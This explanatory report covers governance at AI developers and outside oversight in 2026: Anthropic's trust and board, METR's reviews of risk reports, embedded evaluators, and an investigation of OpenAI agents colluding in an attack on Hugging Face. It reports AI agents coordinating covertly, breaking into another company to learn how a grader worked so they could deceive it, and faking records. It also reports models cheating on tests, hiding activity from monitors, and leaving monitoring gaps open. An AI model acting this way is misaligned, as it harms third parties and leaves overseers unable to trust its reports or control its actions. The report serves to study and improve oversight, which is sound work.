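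Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, by Lichtenberg's figures. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2 percent of the stock but still slightly more than half of the general vote.

The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. That would make it hard for outside shareholders to replace the board quickly, and the trust would become the strongest force in the company. Until then, the founders are the company's senior managers and its most powerful voters. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and board chair.

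### A dispute over a delay

Suppose that an unreleased model sometimes disables its own monitoring in tests. The directors chosen by the trust want to hold it back for three months while staff find out why. The founders think the safeguards are good enough and want to release it next week. The dispute might unfold like this:

1. **The directors ask for evidence.** The trustees cannot order a delay themselves. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, could question the staff who ran the tests.
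2. **The board votes.** If all seven seats are filled and the trust's directors stay united, they win by four votes to three.
3. **The trustees protect their majority.** They can fill an empty seat or replace one of their own directors without asking other shareholders, but they would have to do it before the release.
4. **The board enforces its decision.** If executives ignore the vote, the same majority can dismiss the chief executive. Dario Amodei would probably remain a director, because the founders' share elects his seat.
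5. **The founders respond.** They cannot remove the trust's directors with their 50.1 percent. They can try to win over the trustees, or ask employees to help them overrule the trust. If most of the founders cannot agree among themselves, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

The second step could easily have had a different outcome in 2026. Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the trust a fourth director, but Jay Kreps, another of its choices, resigned in May, so the trust's directors held a majority for only a few weeks. His seat was still empty in early October. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a three-to-three tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule carried over to the listed company, one vacancy is enough to change the board's decision from delaying a release to allowing it.

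With a full board, the trust's directors are strongest at the start, because a board can order a delay in an afternoon, while the founders would need time to organize a vote against the trust. Delaware law also normally requires directors to propose a charter change before shareholders vote on it. This might let the trust's directors slow the founders down further, unless a failsafe already in the documents avoids that step. A delay of a few weeks would probably hold, but a year would give the founders time to overturn it.

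The fourth step is the riskiest for the board, as OpenAI's directors found when staff sided with Sam Altman in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could also threaten to leave, and they have a formal vote on some matters. Many of them joined because they worry about dangerous AI, but a long delay could lower the value of their stock, and they know the founders much better than they know the trustees.

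Investors could sue the directors who voted for the delay, but they would probably lose. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over directors' conduct at MPower Financing, another public benefit corporation, whose lenders had taken control of it. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) reports that the court found no duty to get the highest price for the company. The case involved a change of control rather than a product delay, but directors who need not maximize the company's sale price can presumably give up three months of revenue.

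### Has the trust changed anything?

The trust has certainly changed who sits on the board, but its effect on what Anthropic does is harder to show. In the best example so far, the trust reportedly advised a limited release of Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyberattack abilities, and Anthropic at first offered the model only to selected organizations.

If the report is accurate, the trustees knew about a dangerous model early enough to influence its release. No one has shown the same of OpenAI's safety committee before the Hugging Face attack. But Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including in nearly every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers. That gave Anthropic strong reasons of its own to be careful, and it might well have limited the release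 without any advice. The trust's influence would be clearer if Anthropic had dropped a plan that its executives wanted to keep.

Some evidence also suggests that Anthropic's trust is not a stronger check. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Anthropic for retreating, in the third version of its safety framework, from earlier commitments to pause development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened similar pledges, so having a trust did not set Anthropic apart. The trustees may have agreed with the change, objected and lost, or had little part in it, but none has publicly explained how the trust handled it. They also left a board seat empty for more than four months during a year of serious AI incidents, which suggests that they did not expect to need their majority at short notice.

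### Is the trust too easy to remove?

Skeptics have doubted the trust's power since 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. On this view, Anthropic was taking credit for a safeguard without showing that the trust could act against shareholders' wishes. The complaint about secrecy was fair at the time and remained partly true until Anthropic filed to go public.

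Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, argues that investors' power to remove the trust makes the arrangement workable. There is a good case for this, since the trustees have no money at stake and choose their own successors. The trust also serves a purpose rather than particular people, so it has no named beneficiary who could sue careless trustees. If nobody could remove them, investors would be risking billions of dollars on the judgment of five strangers and the successors they picked. Anthropic might have raised much less money on those terms, or might never have given the trust a majority of the board. If investors would use the removal power only in an emergency, the trustees are still free to act in ordinary disputes.

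The listing weakened this argument, because outside investors can no longer outvote the founders. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the emergency power now belongs mainly to the founders and employees, who may care more about the company's mission than a pension fund would. But the founders run the company, so the people the trust is supposed to check hold most of the votes needed to overrule it.

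The need for employees' votes may be a better protection than it looks. The founders could not ask thousands of people to vote against the trust without explaining why, and a listed company generally has to disclose such votes. Trying to override a safety delay would therefore probably make the dispute public, so the founders might prefer to accept the delay.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

No outside body chooses the directors of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed who was on it. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

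Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works on the most severe risks. Their members understand the models, and their advice may strongly influence decisions. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. It recommended that the company clarify who decides, appoint an executive responsible for risk and arrange an independent audit.

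The institute also wants OpenAI to end management's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. A council of employees can hardly bind management unless a body above management can step in, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. A Google DeepMind council would have to persuade Alphabet's board, which oversees a very large company with many other concerns.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive and controls about 60 percent of the votes, though he owns a much smaller share of the stock. Directors can question him and have a legal duty to respond to serious warnings, but he can replace any of them at the next election. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute also called for a way to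 audit whether Meta follows its safety framework.

Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation and dropped that status in 2024. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking the danger thresholds in xAI's framework to release decisions. An accurate warning might therefore not reach anyone responsible for acting on it.

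| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could delay a model against the chief executive's wishes | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses most and the founders choose the rest | A board majority, if the trust's directors are united and their seats are filled | B |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Safety and Security Committee | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half of the votes | Alphabet's management or board | C- |
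| Meta | Zuckerberg, in effect | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace it | D+ |
| xAI | Musk, in effect | The board of SpaceX, with the same weakness | F |

Founder control can help safety when the founder is worried. Zuckerberg could stop a training run and no shareholder could overrule him, while the head of an ordinary company might lose the job for it. But the outcome then depends on one person's judgment, and a warning is most useful when that judgment is wrong. Anthropic's founders have the same freedom to be cautious and face some resistance if they are not. OpenAI's committee has a firmer right to stop a particular model, because state attorneys general can enforce the agreements behind that right. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable right, and their main advantage is that they can replace directors who fail to act.

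### How far to trust the grades

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, but xAI did not. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

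Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. Only the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate, so the grade does not specifically measure who can overrule management. Because each expert chose how to weight the indicators, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI might owe more to its whistleblowing policy than to its trust. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts broadly agreed.

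The grades are also already out of date, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, before OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, and before Anthropic's founders received their controlling share. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral observer. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose staff member Nathan Calvin helped write the criticism of OpenAI in Not For Private Gain.

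The wide gap between Anthropic and xAI probably reflects a real difference, because it matches what each company has and has not published. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is less reliable. Kolter testified under oath that OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two delays. No public record shows Anthropic's board voting to hold back a model that its founders wanted to release.

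## What have outside reviews found, and what did they change?

Boards rarely disclose how they responded to a warning, but outside reviewers usually publish something. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. In 2026 it also assessed how four developers use AI internally and led an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models.

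### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic wrote its first risk report in 2025 as practice for obligations it might later face under its safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. For example, a model might slip errors into safety research or copy itself out of the company's control.

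What Anthropic showed METR, and how much control it kept over the result, varied from one review to the next.

| Review published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review, test data and answers to questions | Could check it for confidential material |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto it |
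| May 8, 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 | The report, a non-public supplement and answers from the previous review | Could redact or veto it |
| October 20, 2026 | Misaligned behavior by models up to July 2026 | Only the internal version of the report | Could redact or veto it |
| November 5, 2026 | Automation of research by models up to July 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact it, but METR could say so |

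During the pilot, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One was that Anthropic had not penalized its models for writing down bad intentions in their reasoning. Penalties like that can hide a warning sign without removing the danger. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised its report and later disclosed how it had addressed the problem in several models.

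METR could verify few of the other answers. It got permission to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen what the company had written, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

An early draft of the pilot review listed 23 problems with the report, and the final version listed 12. Some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original list, in writing or in conversation. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 could be pursuing a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing any reasoning that would reveal it. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was very low, largely because the model was not capable of doing serious damage.

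### A survey of 16 employees

By 2026 METR was more critical of Anthropic's evidence, though it still accepted the conclusions. Anthropic's newest models had become too good for most of the company's tests of independent research ability. To argue that Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three of them first answered that the model probably could within three months, and two answered that it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

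In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that the follow-up might have pressured those five to change their answers. METR looked at the survey again in May and found more faults. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who saw a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher counted as a no. The survey also opened with a statement that Anthropic would use employees' answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a no.

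METR had also stated in its own March review that all five changed their answers, so a second look at the same evidence corrected METR as well as the company.

METR (2026) wrote in May that, with only the report to go on, it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research during months of public use. The March review had relied on similar reasoning.

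Months of uneventful public use can reassure a reviewer only about a model that is already public, which is a weakness if the aim is to catch dangers early. By the time the May review appeared, Anthropic had built a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

METR's second major objection in March was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR rated itself "uncertain" about this. Models can sometimes recognize an artificial test, and METR (2026) pointed to some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. In its own tests, for instance, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the model's predecessor in 5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

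Anthropic revised its report in response to the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections, six minor ones and one that Anthropic had already answered privately. All nine concerned what the report argued or disclosed, and Anthropic did not have to change the model or its safeguards to resolve them. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and advises readers to use the first review, because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it. Publishing both is good practice, because readers who had only the second would see a fairly mild review of a fairly sound report.

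METR also softened some criticisms because of private explanations that Anthropic did not add to the report. In one case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the model's true score was probably lower. This was good news about the model, but it made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report might contain errors nobody had caught.

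### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its next full risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in a filter for chemical and biological dangers for eleven months. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the previous report, so its approval of other sections offered no assurance about that filter.

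Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review relatively lightweight because they saw no evidence beyond the internal report. But for the November review, Anthropic gave METR data on how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses at each stage, shared test scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview staff.

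The extra access led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's framework sets this threshold at the point where the company's models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

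METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below or well above the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

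Anthropic and its reviewer therefore disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared, and Anthropic decides which answer counts under its own framework. The disagreement may still matter in practice, because Anthropic wrote in the February report that it would need to produce more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that its models could not automate research.

METR may also have influenced how Anthropic defines the threshold. In May it complained that Anthropic's argument considered only full automation of research, although AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February, and the threshold now measures the speed of progress.

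### What readers could not see

METR judged Anthropic's early redactions to be mostly fair. Those in the pilot report were small and marked in the text, and covered technical details that would have helped competitors. At METR's request, Anthropic summarized one redacted point, about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The March 2026 report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and taught the public little, though the company could have released part of one. METR also had minor objections to two labels, one of which described a passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

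In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review. The company's stated purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

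Anthropic's reason is serious, because a recipe for faster AI research could make the danger worse if other companies copied it. But readers have to trust METR on the most important points. Cotra notes that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI now causes most of the speed-up. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

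Giving a reviewer more access does not always mean that the public learns more. METR saw far more in 2026 than in 2025 and reached a more important conclusion, but outsiders can hardly check it, whereas they could follow most of METR's reasoning in 2025. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment required them. He endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let at least some people outside the company and METR see the full evidence.

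### Four developers at once

In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had tested the companies' internal models, read the models' reasoning, and examined non-public information about how the companies control the AI agents that work for them. The exercise covered February 16 to March 16.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could include in the public version, but it had no editorial control over METR's conclusions, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own summary. METR states that, except where noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

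This arrangement protects conclusions better than a veto does, but the companies still influenced the report without needing to edit it. Participants could leave silently, so a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR has also acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims. It was probably right to think that a report with some omissions was better than none.

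The main finding, as summarized in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), was that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations but could not have made them very hard to stop.

METR was looking for the right kind of danger, but its review covered only one month, ending in March, so it could not detect the notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other on an internal server two months later. METR published its report on May 19, a week after the notes began and about a week before OpenAI staff noticed them. The report could have given OpenAI a reason to take the notes seriously, but the company has not said whether the people who saw them had read it.

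### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on July 29, eight days after disclosing its part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published a 91-page report on August 26.

The agreement limited the reviewers to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

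Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the period they studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credits the investigators with adding details about the agents' communication to what OpenAI had presented at the Black Hat conference.

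The investigators also worked out why the agents attacked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject a code they had not earned, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

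This explanation is useful for preventing a repeat. Agents that will attack another company to find out how someone is grading them are a more general problem than agents that want to steal an answer key. To prevent theft, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding the answers better.

Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their actions. The investigators found faked entries in about 7 percent of the records they evaluated, all of them small experiments. Most agents knew that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

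OpenAI was more open during the investigation than the agreement required. It first supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided nearly 1,200 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the larger set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the message board's activity. OpenAI then limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the more than 100 they had used in their private report.

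The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. One did not clearly identify an attempt to plant malicious code at Hugging Face as deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that their AI assistants had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. The report's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its accounts of what particular agents intended.

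### What the investigators could not examine

The agreement excluded nearly all decisions by OpenAI's staff from the investigation. The investigators did not examine the incidents in training that began in May or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also did not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the attack, or what it planned to change. As a result, no independent reviewer has published an account of why the tests continued after June 27.

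OpenAI's own report did not fill this gap. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) found that it contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture, and thought the outside report was much more revealing. Together, the two reports explain the agents' behavior in detail but barely explain the managers' behavior.

On July 28, the day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate incidents in which AI agents defy what people want. It covers the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share the results. OpenAI's terms left out three of those questions:

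- **Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.** To answer this, investigators would need records of other incidents, including any that OpenAI had not made public.
- **Whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.** The obvious way to find out is to put the same model in new situations. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.
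- **How the behavior arose in training, and how to correct it.** This would take access to training records and probably to earlier versions of the model.

A full investigation would therefore need access to the model and its history as well as to records of the attack. OpenAI had good reason to lock the model away, since the model had just led an attack on another company. But OpenAI could have let investigators test it in a secure environment, which might have revealed whether its replacement was likely to behave the same way.

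The investigators admit that they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outsiders in. They write that this influenced some judgment calls about drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation had some effect beyond its report. OpenAI drew on it for its own report, and METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on the subject at a Senate hearing on September 30 (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI also tightened its monitoring and its rules for stopping dangerous tests, but the investigators probably deserve little credit for this because they had no mandate to examine either.

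### How often did a review change a decision?

There are seven of these reviews, counting the two documents METR published on November 5 as one. No public evidence shows that any of them led a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. The pilot came closest to changing a decision. METR recommended that Anthropic avoid putting unnecessary pressure on its models' reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps to do this in future models.

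The reviews changed the public record much more often. Anthropic rewrote parts of two risk reports in response to METR's criticism, and METR expected it to correct the miscounted survey answer in a third. Without the Hugging Face investigation, the public might not have had an explanation of the agents' motives. The Frontier Risk Report and the November assessment both published conclusions that outsiders could not have reached themselves.

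This count may understate the reviewers' influence, because companies seldom announce that an outsider changed their minds. METR's private reports to the four developers in 2026 could have led to undisclosed changes. A manager who expects a reviewer to ask about a weak test may also fix it beforehand, as OpenAI's executives may do before meeting their safety committee.

Timing is probably the main reason the reviews haven't changed decisions. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were already in public use when METR published its reviews of them. The August 2026 report described Anthropic's models as they stood on July 15, and METR's reviews of the report appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. Those delays are roughly as long as the usual interval between major releases, and METR had already evaluated a newer model, Opus 5.5, in September. A review this late can improve the next risk report but can't stop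 the release of the model it describes.

The reviews also went mainly to people who could not overrule management. METR's accounts of its first three Anthropic reviews describe exchanges with staff, through a shared Slack channel and written questions, and mention no contact with directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when the report came out, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

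## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

METR published most of its reviews of Anthropic's models after those models were publicly available. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, might find a danger while there is still time to stop a release. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in. By early December, six METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal systems, and four organizations had agreed to work at OpenAI on narrower terms. One of the four, Apollo Research, had already complained publicly about how little it could see.

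### What an embedded evaluator can see

External evaluators usually test a nearly finished model over the internet by giving it tasks and studying its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reveals little about how the company itself uses the model, such as which systems the model can reach and whether anyone is monitoring it. The paper proposes giving embedded evaluators the same access as the employees who assess the company's risks or its senior alignment researchers.

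With that access, an evaluator can follow a model through training. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. During one stage of o3's training, the rate at which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. A tester who received only the finished model could have measured the final rate, but would have missed the increase and had little chance of working out its cause.

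An embedded evaluator can also check whether the company's own tests work. When Anthropic studied Hacker-Opus, a model prone to pursuing rewards at the expense of its real task, the company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment. But the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, so an outsider who saw only the test results would have been wrongly reassured.

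The best evidence for embedding evaluators comes from a trial in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The evaluator could remove the label by changing a single setting, and the monitors then no longer covered the agent. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. The evaluator also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored when other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

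This small trial covered only some of one company's monitors, but it found weaknesses before they were known to have caused harm, and at least one repair followed immediately.

Embedded evaluators can learn from engineers which alerts their colleagues ignore and which written procedures nobody follows. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. An evaluator who attends the meeting where managers decide whether to continue a test can see how those managers respond to bad news, which the minutes may not show.

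Charnock and colleagues warn that staff might censor themselves when an evaluator is present, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator cannot read. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for months may also grow too sympathetic to them. Possible remedies include rotating the evaluators and asking colleagues who work elsewhere to check their findings.

Other industries have long managed these problems. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. These inspectors and examiners work for the government and companies have to admit them, whereas AI developers choose whether to let evaluators in.

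### The September pledges

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he offered the evaluators ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable.

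Sam Altman followed on September 12 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). He was under some pressure to match Anthropic because details of the Hugging Face attack had recently alarmed many people in the field. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for embedded evaluation.

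Neither promise settled who would decide what an evaluator needed to see. On September 22 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A repair period is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. But a company can use a period with no firm limit to keep an embarrassing finding private for months.

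Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, welcomed the promises but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The need for resources is easy to underestimate. During METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI that summer, their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing.

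### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

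Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and share their evidence and conclusions.

METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, and Amodei's exception for commercially sensitive information is broad enough to allow the same in future reports. Even with a ban on redacting unfavorable findings, the company could still remove the evidence that would persuade a skeptical reader.

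*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays. In October, Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Accenture's work will include testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment.

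### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on November 16. They focus first on models in training and internal use, the stages where the Hugging Face attack began. The four organizations have different tasks.

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo planned to work in two stages and publish two reports.

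METR's first task is to look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can choose what to look for, using checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and records from OpenAI's monitors. The two organizations also have a preliminary agreement to test the monitors, after a recent exercise of the same kind.

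Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing its task properly. It plans to work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks from early December.

Interpretability researchers from Goodfire, who study models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire intends to publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but an organization whose main job is to help the training team is poorly placed to judge that team for the public.

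The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's and Transluce's at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff, as announced | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past records and safety documents |
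| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Staff | Six | Six | No number announced |
| Who approves the evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
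| Publication | Risk assessments, with no veto by Anthropic | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, covering released models only |
| Disputes | Unclear | Probably the same route as Transluce's, since OpenAI published common protocols | An OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Transluce can also approach directly |

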